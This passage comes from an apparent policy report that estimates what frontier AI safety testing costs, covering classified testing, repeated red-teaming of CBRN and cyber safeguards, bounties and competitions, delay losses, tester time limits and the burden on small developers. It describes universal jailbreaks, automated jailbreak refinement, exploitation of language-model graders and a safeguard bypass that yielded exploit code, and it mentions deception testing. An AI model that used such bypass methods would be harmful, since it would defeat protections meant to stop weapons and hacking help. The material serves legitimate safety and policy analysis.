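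The NNSA already has cleared weapons specialists and secure places for them to work. A developer that hands its model to such an agency doesn't have to hire its own specialists or build its own secure room. The developer still needs a few employees with clearances to discuss the results, engineers to help set up the model, and a safe way to deliver it. Two employees working on this for four weeks would cost $48,000. The developer in the example, which built its own room and tested four models a year, spent $350,000 per model.

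Getting the model onto the classified computers is probably the hardest part. If they can't connect to the developer's computers, somebody has to put a copy of the model on a machine inside the secure facility. The agency then has to protect the model's weights as well as its own information. A large model also needs a lot of computing power, and either the agency or the developer has to pay for the machines. They can't easily rent ordinary cloud computers for the two weeks of a test.

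CAISI plans to do this kind of classified testing on models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, so the centre doesn't need its own expert in every subject. NIST didn't say in its announcement of the agreements who pays for computing or for the developer's staff. If each side pays its own employees and the government provides the rooms, taxpayers pay for most of the secure site.

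Testing under Executive Order 14409 is harder to budget for because the framework is unpublished. Outsiders can't tell where the NSA will run the models, whether it will need copies of the weights, what security it expects from developers, or who will supply the computers. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that the order lets the government tell developers their results "as appropriate", so they may not learn them. Hickok (2026) warns in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without security clearances may be left out. If she is right, even a company that leaves all the testing to the government may need cleared employees to find out what went wrong and fix it.

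The order gives the government 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier draft, which makes fast delivery more important. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the change would let companies take part without delaying their releases. But if moving a model into a classified facility took three weeks, only nine days would be left for testing. A developer could avoid this by preparing the transfer while the model was still in training, but it would then have to pay for cleared staff and secure delivery before knowing whether the NSA would want to test the model.

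## What does repeated red-teaming of safeguards cost?

After release, a model's safeguards have to hold against anyone with an account. Red-teamers mainly look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past the safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a subject. Someone trying to build a weapon needs many detailed answers, so a universal jailbreak is far more dangerous than one that gets a single answer.

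### Why one round is not enough

A good red-teaming result applies only to the version tested. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype of its filters for CBRN questions. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to sell.

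Anthropic then built filters that refused far fewer requests, and outsiders attacked those too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 serious weaknesses in one such system, each an attack that got the system to answer at least six of eight test questions in reasonable detail. Four of the attacks got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find.

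A developer may need a new round of red-teaming even if it changes neither the model nor the filters. One attack on the prototype looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced its success to a mistake in installing the filter. A routine software update could introduce a similar mistake. Attackers also find new methods, and a released model has far more users than any test team can imitate.

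Anthropic's newest filters did better, with one serious weakness found in about 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a million attempts by the public would find about five, though the developer can ban many of the people trying. A single discovery is weak evidence, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 36,000 attempts to one in 7.8 million. Even if the new filters were no better than the ones with 13 known weaknesses, a test of this size would find one weakness or none about 12% of the time. Stronger evidence of an improvement would require more attempts, which would cost more.

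### Attack, repair and retest

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards in many rounds, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

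Repairs vary widely in size, and a developer can't tell in advance which kind it will need. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak, found by government testers, that pointed to a whole class of weaknesses and led the company to redesign the safeguard instead of patching it. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, two engineers working for a day would cost $2,400, while six working for three months would cost $450,000.

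Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a price for the joint tests, but both put a lot of work into them. OpenAI supplied unreleased safeguards, models with reduced safeguards and custom setups, and let the testers read its monitoring models' reasoning. Anthropic let testers see its filters' scores in real time and kept in daily contact with them at critical stages. Three engineers spending half their time on such tests for 15 weeks would cost a company $135,000, even if the government paid all its own staff.

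This access makes testing more efficient, so the hours a government team needs don't reliably indicate how long a criminal would need. OpenAI had also switched off its account bans for the testers. By the end of the 2025 work, finding a universal attack set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they found one. Specialists can still get past the safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that UK AISI's red team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

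A new model, a redesigned safeguard or a newly discovered attack can trigger another round of red-teaming. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch after February 2026. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it repeated jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that the repairs still worked (regression testing). It also began a new wave of attacks with its latest software. Because people keep attacking a model between launches, the company has a round-the-clock programme for investigating new findings.

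### Four ways to buy the work

| | What the developer pays for | What it is good at finding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Salaries all year | Flaws in unreleased designs, repairs that no longer work | May share the designers' blind spots |
| Contracted specialists | Days of work | Complex attacks that need deep knowledge | Few people can do it, and they have to learn the system |
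| Bounties and competitions | Successful attacks, and staff to check them | Many different attacks | The developer can't control how hard people try |
| Automated red-teaming | Computing and engineers | Large numbers of attacks, including variations on old ones | Unreliable at judging whether an answer is dangerous |

Five specialists on contract for two weeks cost $60,000, the same as the biology red-team priced earlier. Five full-time employees at the same hourly rate cost $1.5 million a year, so on wages alone a permanent team is cheaper only if the company runs more than 25 such rounds a year. A permanent team can also build tools and help with repairs between rounds, and with a permanent team the company doesn't have to show its unreleased safeguards to outsiders.

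Bounties don't replace specialists. Participants in one of Anthropic's bounty programmes made 569,000 attempts on an earlier version of its newest filters, and no single attack got the model to answer all eight questions as fully as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated the filters.

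### What bounties and competitions have paid

OpenAI's biology bounties pay mainly for universal jailbreaks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first one that got the model to answer ten test questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same amount for one that got answers to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. OpenAI selects the participants and makes them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so other developers can't easily learn from their findings.

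Competitions are more open. Gray Swan, a company that hosts them, held its first in 2024 and ran a large one with UK AISI in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people took part, according to Croft's *Agent Red-Teaming*, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successful attacks on 22 models. The competition tested whether people could make AI agents misbehave, so it provides little evidence about CBRN safeguards. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind paid for the prizes, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*.

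| Programme | Participants | Effort | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's first competition, 2024 | 631 | 100,000 attempts | $40,000 in all |
| Anthropic's prototype filters, reported January 2025 | About 183 active | 4,720 hours | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 in all |
| UK AISI competition, March–April 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | $171,800 in all |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty, from September 2025 | Selected applicants | Not published | $25,000 top reward |
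| Anthropic's newest filters, reported January 2026 | Not published | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | $35,000 top reward |
| OpenAI's ongoing biology bounty, from July 2026 | Selected applicants | Not published | $50,000 top reward |

Prizes are growing, and Gray Swan has also announced a $300,000 challenge, which it describes as the largest prize pool yet.

Anthropic's $95,000 in bounties comes to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 because the number of hours is uncertain. Specialists charging $150 an hour would have cost $708,000 for the same hours. Bounties look cheap because people who find nothing earn little or nothing. Prizes in the UK AISI competition came to about 10 cents per attempt and $2.77 per successful attack.

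These figures exclude computing costs, the fees of the company that runs the programme, and pay for the experts who judge the results. Anthropic's participants submitted 113 reports. If an expert spent four hours on each at $150 an hour, checking them would cost $67,800, almost as much as the rewards.

If nobody wins a bounty, it costs very little, but the developer may not know whether nobody won because its safeguards are strong or because the reward was too small. Suppose a specialist who normally earns $150 an hour expects a universal jailbreak to take 100 hours, which is how long one of the attacks on Anthropic's filters took. That time is worth $15,000, so a $25,000 reward is worth trying for only if the chance of winning is at least 60%. With a $50,000 reward, a 30% chance is enough. Doubling the reward could therefore attract skilled people who had stayed away.

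A developer that enters a model in a red-teaming competition should expect someone to get past its safeguards at least once. NIST reports that in another contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 frontier models and succeeded against every one. For its money, the developer gets a list of weaknesses to repair.

### Can software replace the specialists?

Software already does much of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that probe the new model and change their approach based on its answers. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. This standard is demanding because an attack with a 1% chance of working has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. Few companies would pay people to try every question 100 times.

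People in bounty programmes probably use software as well, since the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newest filters came to about 114 for every hour of work. Anthropic also reports that government testers built a system that refined a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

Software is less reliable at judging the answers. In Anthropic's first programme, language models graded each answer by comparing it with an unprotected model's answer. The most successful participants mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. The grader could also miss a dangerous answer. A developer that trusted the grader might spend weeks repairing a harmless flaw or leave a serious one in place.

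When SecureBio tested a version of Astra with reduced biological safeguards, one answer earned full credit on both of the test's criteria. But SecureBio's experts raised concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it was unclear whether it would work in practice. For its nuclear safeguard, Anthropic relied on the expertise of the NNSA and the national laboratories.

Another reason to keep people involved is that developers train their safeguards against automated attacks, so the safeguards may become good at stopping those attacks and little else. OpenAI guards against this by taking half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker model that it did not use in training. Cunningham and colleagues still conclude that automated tests need regular human red-teaming alongside them.

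Automation can still greatly reduce the cost of specialists. Suppose software reports 1,000 successful attacks on a CBRN safeguard. If a specialist spent half an hour on each, checking them all would cost $75,000. If the software could sort them into 100 groups and the specialist checked one from each, the cost would fall to $7,500. The saving would be larger in cyber testing, where a program can often check whether an attack worked. For CBRN questions, it is plausible that software will replace specialists in finding attacks, but not yet in judging what those attacks produce.

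### The cost of a year of red-teaming

The yearly cost of repeated red-teaming is roughly

annual cost = R × (P × D × W + E) + B

where R is the number of rounds, P the number of specialists, D the days each works per round, W their day rate, E the cost of repairs after each round, and B the year's bounty payments.

A hypothetical developer hires five specialists for ten days per round at $1,200 a day each, or $60,000 in total. After each round, three engineers spend ten days on repairs, which costs $36,000. The developer runs two rounds for each release, one to find weaknesses and one to test the repairs. It also runs a round every quarter on models it has already released, and pays $100,000 a year in bounties, close to what Anthropic's first programme paid.

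| | Two releases a year | Six releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 8 | 16 |
| Specialists | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| Repairs | $288,000 | $576,000 |
| Bounties | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $868,000 | $1,636,000 |
| Cost per release | $434,000 | $273,000 |

Tripling the number of releases raises the total cost by 88%, because the quarterly rounds and the bounty cost the same however many models the developer releases. If a developer ran no quarterly rounds but funded a separate $100,000 bounty for each model, its total cost would triple, from $584,000 to $1.75 million.

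The size of each round affects the total even more. Besides its work with UK AISI, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns for its biological safeguards. Each campaign averaged about 1,670 hours, compared with 400 in the example, and would cost $250,000 at the same rate. Rounds of that size would bring the yearly total to $2.4 million for two releases and $4.7 million for six. Round-the-clock cover for new attacks, estimated earlier at up to $1.3 million a year, would be extra in either case.

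A developer can save money by putting several models behind the same filters. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the strength of the filters affects test results more than the choice of model. If four of the six releases in the example needed one round instead of two, the developer would save $384,000. But Anthropic's newest system relies partly on signals from inside the model it protects, so the company can't simply move it to a new model and rely on the old test results.

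## What does a full testing programme come to, in money and time?

At the prices worked out so far, a developer that releases two models a year would spend about $0.9 million to $2.4 million a year on a basic testing programme, or $3.6 million to $18.1 million on a full one. These totals are calculated mostly from assumptions, so they are only a rough guide.

The basic programme consists of question sets, contracted experts and a sandbox hosted by an outside company. The full one adds human trials, cyber ranges and staff with security clearances. Both use the $150 an hour assumed earlier, or $300,000 a year for a full-time employee. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a similar rate of $148 an hour for cybersecurity consultants, from a website that collects contract rates (Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*).

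### A basic programme

| Yearly item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN question sets | $24,000: shared sets, one engineer for two weeks per release | $266,000: the same, plus a private set that costs $483,000 and lasts two years |
| CBRN red-teaming | $120,000: five biologists for two weeks per release | $480,000: five specialists in each of the four domains |
| Cyber tests | $7,000: 355 attempts at short challenges per release, at AISI's average of $10 each | $62,000: the same attempts at the low token limit and the April Mythos price |
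| Hosted sandbox | $48,000: setup and checks for each release | $161,000: the same, plus live monitoring and a person on watch for two weeks per release |
| Safeguard red-teaming | $384,000: two rounds per release, with repairs | $868,000: the same, plus quarterly rounds and a $100,000 bounty |
| Management | $300,000: one employee | $600,000: two employees |
| Total | $883,000 | $2,437,000 |

Safeguard red-teaming and management make up 77% of the low total and 60% of the high one. The managers schedule the tests, prepare the model for outside testers and brief the executives who decide on the release. The number of managers is a guess, but somebody has to do this work even if outsiders run every test. Computing adds little to the cost of a programme at this level.

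The sandbox figures assume that the host charges what the developer would spend to build and monitor its own sandbox. A host with many customers might charge less.

Contractors' rates affect the total more. The Future Society assumed $3,000 a day for an outside expert when it costed the EU's draft rules in 2023, two and a half times the $1,200 used here. At that rate, the low total rises to $1.4 million and the high total to $3.9 million.

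### A full programme

| Yearly item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN question sets | $266,000: shared sets and one private set | $990,000: shared sets and a private set for each domain |
| CBRN red-teaming | $480,000: two weeks in each domain per release | $960,000: four weeks in each domain per release |
| Uplift studies | $500,000: a $1 million laboratory trial every second year | $4,980,000: a laboratory trial with 694 people and a paper study every year |
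| Cyber tests | $282,000: short challenges and one range at full price, with a new range every second year | $3,952,000: high token limits, two ranges, a new range every year, timings by human experts and 20 unpublished flaws |
| Secure environment | $271,000: a watched sandbox, with a government agency running the classified tests | $3,038,000: watch staff all year, a classified room and three cleared specialists |
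| Safeguard red-teaming | $868,000: eight rounds of 400 hours and a bounty | $2,388,000: eight rounds of 1,670 hours and a bounty |
| Management | $900,000: three employees | $1,800,000: six employees |
| Total | $3,567,000 | $18,108,000 |

In the high case, uplift studies, cyber tests and the secure environment account for two-thirds of the total. In the low case, management and safeguard red-teaming account for about half.

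The laboratory trial in the high case is large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success rate on a task as hard as the one in Cambridge. Assuming the same cost per participant as in Cambridge, about $6,100, the trial would cost $4.2 million.

A developer could take four decisions that would together remove $7.8 million from the high total:

| Decision | Yearly saving |
|---|---|
| Run a trial the size of the Cambridge one, for $1 million | $3.2 million |
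| Buy no unpublished software flaws | $2 million |
| Page on-call staff when an alarm sounds instead of keeping someone on watch | Up to $1.3 million |
| Let a government agency run the classified tests | $1.3 million |

The first two savings weaken the tests. A smaller trial could miss a modest uplift, and a cyber test without unpublished flaws is a weaker guide to what a model could do to well-maintained software. The last saving doesn't have to weaken the tests, but it depends on the agency having time to test the developer's model.

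The question sets may cost more than the figure in the table. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, built a set of 600 chemistry questions with the federal testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. At the ten hours per question assumed earlier, a set that size would cost $900,000, nearly twice the table's figure. Scale has already run its set on about 30 models, so the cost would be about $30,000 per model. Scale has kept the questions private, which should keep the set useful for longer.

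Each further release adds about $292,000 to the low total for a basic programme and $1.9 million to the high total for a full one. The totals exclude legal work, outside audits, running safeguards after release, and investigating anything that goes wrong.

### Published estimates mostly price something smaller

The Future Society worked out what the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have added to a developer's costs for each model:

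| Item | Model trained with 10²⁴ operations | Model trained with 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1,414,000 |

The internal figure for the smaller model covers three months of work by five people at San Francisco salaries. The Future Society assumed that this work would take a third longer with each tenfold increase in training computation.

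The external figure rises faster because it includes the cost of repeating a failed evaluation. The memo assumes a 10% chance that the smaller model will need a second evaluation and a 90% chance that the larger one will. On its assumptions, one strict three-month evaluation would cost about €216,000, nearly half of it for the developer's own employees who support the evaluators.

Evaluating two of the larger models a year would cost €2.1 million, slightly less than the high total for a basic programme and far less than the high total for a full one. The memo's figure covers only work beyond the red-teaming that developers already did, so it estimates the cost of compliance. It excludes the cost of a laboratory trial or a classified room. It is also based on Parliament's draft, which differs from the law the EU adopted.

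Rinehart's estimate for New York is lower still. In June 2025 he had leading language models read the state's RAISE Act and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply with it. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year (Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). At $150 an hour, that is $161,000 to $422,000 in the first year and $42,000 to $240,000 in each later year.

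He was estimating the cost of the bill as it stood in committee, when it applied to models costing at least $100 million to train and required regular third-party audits and five years of testing records. The law New York enacted requires no independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The estimated compliance hours can't cover a serious testing programme either. Red-teaming two models in all four CBRN domains takes 3,200 specialist hours, more than the highest estimate for complying with the whole bill. The language models' estimates seem to cover mainly protocols, records and reports, which may be the right compliance cost for a developer that already tests.

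Asking language models is also a shaky method. Rinehart had earlier tried it on a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Claude estimated 1,140 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. The official estimate was 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, which works out to 333 hours each for 15 companies or 1,000 each for five. Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic" and presents them as a check on official figures, which he thinks tend to be too low. The three models could share a bias, though, and their estimates don't come from direct experience of compliance work.

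The official analyses of California's SB 53 estimate costs to the state but not to developers. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) expected the state's Department of Justice to need about $2 million a year and eight staff to handle incident reports and enforce the bill. That estimate was for a July 2025 version that would have required audits from 2030, a requirement the final law dropped. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) records that the governor's budget later proposed $2.2 million for the department in 2026–27 and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services, a total of $2.8 million for ten posts.

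A state regulator can add to developers' costs by charging fees. In January 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative, separate from SB 53, that would create a commission to oversee frontier AI companies. The commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars a year, and the companies would pay most of that. A company could be charged up to 0.5% of its California revenue each year, so one earning $1 billion there could pay $5 million, which is more than the low total for a full testing programme.

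Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to pay for annual audits. The requirement starts in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Thirty days of an auditor's time at $3,000 a day would cost $90,000, and employees would also spend time answering the auditor's questions.

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a quality management system would cost roughly €330,000 and technical documentation €20,000 to €30,000. These estimates were for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and The Future Society applied them to general-purpose models. They don't include the cost of evaluations for CBRN or cyber risks.

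### What a delay costs

Testing delays a launch only while the model is otherwise ready for release. Suppose the question sets take one week, the expert tests of dangerous abilities take two, and an attack on the safeguards, the repairs and a second attack take two weeks each. The work takes nine weeks in sequence, or seven if the first attack on the safeguards happens alongside the expert tests. A laboratory trial takes so long that a developer would have to run it on an earlier model.

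The loss from a delay is

loss = (daily margin with the new model − daily margin without it) × days of delay

where the margin is revenue minus the cost of serving customers.

A hypothetical developer takes in $20 million a day and keeps $8 million after paying for computing and other running costs. A new model would raise its revenue to $23 million a day and the amount it keeps to $9 million. Delaying the model's release by 30 days would therefore cost the developer ($9 million − $8 million) × 30 = $30 million.

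The estimated loss from the delay is $30 million. The developer's total revenue over the same period is 23 times that, at $690 million, but most of it keeps coming in because customers go on paying for the old model. The loss is also smaller because serving more customers would have cost money. Some sales may only be postponed, in which case even $30 million is too high.

The loss grows if a rival launches during the delay and takes customers. If the rival's launch cut the margin on the old model from $8 million to $7 million a day for all 30 days, the loss would double to $60 million, and some customers might never return. A developer with no earlier model to sell would lose the new model's entire margin during the delay.

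Even the high total for a full year of testing is less than $30 million. For a company of this size, the time testing takes is a greater burden than the money.

A 30-day delay can take up most of the time a model would have led its rivals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test scores into one Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but between February 2024 and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times and the median model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A model that would have led for 49 days loses 61% of that time if it launches 30 days late and its rivals keep to their planned dates. A model that would have led for less than 30 days never leads. The American AI Security Act would allow reviews of up to 60 days, which is longer than the median lead.

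This comparison overstates the damage in some ways. The 30 days under Executive Order 14409 is a maximum, and the developer can use the time for its own tests. If all the leading developers wait equally long, they still launch in the same order. A model also keeps earning money after another overtakes it on an index, and most models never lead the index.

### The 18-day suspension

An export-control order made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for 18 days in June 2026. The order applied to models already on sale, so the 18 days don't measure how long a government test can delay a model.

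According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, and released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of this, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to either model. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models down for everyone.

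On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, where the 18-day count ends, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

The trigger is fairly clear, but the government's reasoning is not. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and that nobody has publicly established whether a third party checked them before the order. Anthropic says the commerce secretary's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk in March. Rasser says some people would call the order retaliation, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

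Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor because every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration of the exploit. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both very strong.

An ordinary pre-release test has a planned length and takes place before customers depend on the model. This order took effect at once, three days after launch, with no published standard for ending it. Rasser attributes this to the lack of a standard process for judging such a claim and choosing a proportionate response. A developer therefore can't use the 18 days to estimate how long to allow for a government review.

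The case is better evidence of how a weakness can hurt a developer after launch. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests, which makes the product slightly worse. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards, but this extra spending didn't prevent the suspension.

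Anthropic gave no figure for lost sales. Customers could still use its older models, so the formula for delay also applies here. For the hypothetical developer, 18 days would cost $18 million. The real cost per day may be higher after launch than before it, because some customers will have started building on the new model.

Anthropic later promised to provide technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. A developer that made the same promises would have to add the cost of both to the budgets above.

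### How long testers get

Outside testers have recently had between three working days and about three weeks to test a new model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked some of the entries by hand.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Reported time |
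|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
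| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Only the testing of GPT-5 came close to that. METR first got access four weeks before the release and worked for three of them. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of the 20 days.

The table doesn't prove that testing periods are shrinking. Many developers disclose no period at all, and the testers were doing different jobs. METR mostly measures how well a model works on its own, while SecureBio tested for biological risk. Testers may also have had an earlier version of the model than the public got. Better evidence of a decline comes from testers who told Axios that their time had fallen from weeks to days, though Axios doesn't say how many testers told it this.

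Slow access makes a short testing period worse. Axios reports that researchers often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. A full run of AISI's short challenges at the high token limit could use 17.75 billion tokens. Testers would need to average about 68,000 tokens a second, day and night, to finish within three days, or about 7,300 to finish within four weeks. If they can't get that rate, they have to lower the token limit or drop some of the tasks, and either change could cause them to miss a dangerous ability.

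A short testing period sometimes produces no result. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before launch, and had less time than that to test it. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. The developer avoided a delay by launching without one.

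Testers have little power to insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing periods and limited access to that dependence.

In the invented example, extending a test from one week to four would cost the developer $21 million in delay, more than the high budget for a full year. The developer therefore has an incentive to cut the test short, which would save far more than hiring cheaper testers.

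Avoiding a later suspension rarely changes that. An extra week of testing costs $7 million. If its only benefit to the company were a lower chance of an $18 million suspension, it would have to cut that chance by 39 percentage points to pay for itself. This calculation excludes the harm a dangerous model could do to other people, so a developer that considers only its own costs will probably test too briefly.

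Starting earlier can give testers more time with less delay to the launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training, mainly because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company before release. But an early version may be weaker than the final one, so testers have to repeat the most important work. Three weeks on an early version and one on the final model would give them the 20 business days that the European code recommends and delay the launch by only a week. An extra week of red-teaming in all four CBRN domains would cost $120,000, whereas the invented developer would lose $21 million by waiting three more weeks.

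## Can smaller developers afford it?

A developer with $500 million in annual revenue could afford even the most expensive testing programme priced above. A developer with $20 million could probably manage the basic programme, but the full one would take between 18% and 91% of its revenue.

| Annual revenue | Basic programme, $0.9 million to $2.4 million | Full programme, $3.6 million to $18.1 million |
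|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.001% to 0.004% | 0.005% to 0.03% |
| $500 million | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.7% to 3.6% |
| $20 million | 4% to 12% | 18% to 91% |

The shares differ so much because the price of a test hardly depends on how many customers the developer has. A virologist charges start-ups and large companies the same daily rate, and a laboratory trial needs the same number of participants for both.

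Releasing one model a year instead of two would cut the cost of the cheapest basic programme by a third, from $883,000 to $591,000. The most expensive full programme would fall by only about a tenth, to $16.2 million. At $300,000 per employee, that is still the cost of 54 people, which may be more than a small start-up's entire staff.

Comparing testing costs with revenue can make them look less affordable than they are for a young company that lives on investors' money. Developer P, from the earlier comparison of thresholds, had revenue of $40 million a year but spent about $100 million a year on AI. The most expensive programme would cost 45% of its revenue but 18% of its AI spending. The cheapest full programme would cost 9% of its revenue and 4% of its AI spending.

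### Testing compared with training

For a developer that trains its own large model, testing may cost little compared with training. An Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can do up to 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, training with 10²⁵ operations would take about 22 million chip-hours, or about $33 million at an assumed rent of $1.50 per chip-hour.

The table assumes that a developer trains one model a year and releases two versions of it.

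| Training operations | Training cost (arithmetic) | Cheapest basic programme | Full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | $33 million | 2.7% of training cost | 11% to 55% |
| 10²⁶ | $330 million | 0.3% | 1.1% to 5.5% |
| 10²⁷ | $3.3 billion | 0.03% | 0.1% to 0.5% |

Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the real training costs may be lower and testing's share higher. But the table leaves out failed attempts and experiments. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run.

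For the leading developers, testing has probably become a smaller part of the cost of a model. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the largest models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They estimated that the hardware and energy to train GPT-4 cost $40 million, and projected a $1 billion training run by the start of 2027. (Estimates based on cloud rental prices, like the arithmetic above, are about twice as high on average.) *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) still put the growth at a factor of between 2 and 3.5 a year. The most expensive testing programme would add 1.8% to the cost of a $1 billion training run. A year later, it would add 0.8% if training costs grew by a factor of 2.4 and the testing cost stayed the same.

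The trend runs the other way for a follower, a developer that trains a model about as capable as last year's leaders. Better chips and methods make such a model cheaper every year, while biologists, trial participants and guarded rooms don't get cheaper. If the cost of testing stays the same, then

testing as a share of training cost after t years = T × gᵗ / K

where T is the yearly cost of testing, K is today's training cost, and g is the factor by which training gets cheaper each year.

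Cottier and colleagues used a rate of hardware improvement that makes g about 1.38. At that rate, the cheapest full testing programme for a $33 million model would rise from 11% of the training cost to 28% in three years. If better training methods raised g to an assumed value of 2, the share would reach 86% in the same period.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favoured thresholds based on training computation partly because more computation costs more, so a threshold spares small developers. But they warned that as training gets cheaper, more developers with little money will cross any fixed threshold, making the rules more burdensome. That is a reason to raise the threshold, although better methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, which is a reason to lower it.

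Testing is easier to afford for a follower whose model is clearly harmless, because it can stop after the automated question sets, which are also getting cheaper to run. A follower whose cheap model has reached a dangerous level will struggle more, because it also needs specialists and trials, whose prices haven't fallen.

### Do testing rules keep small companies out?

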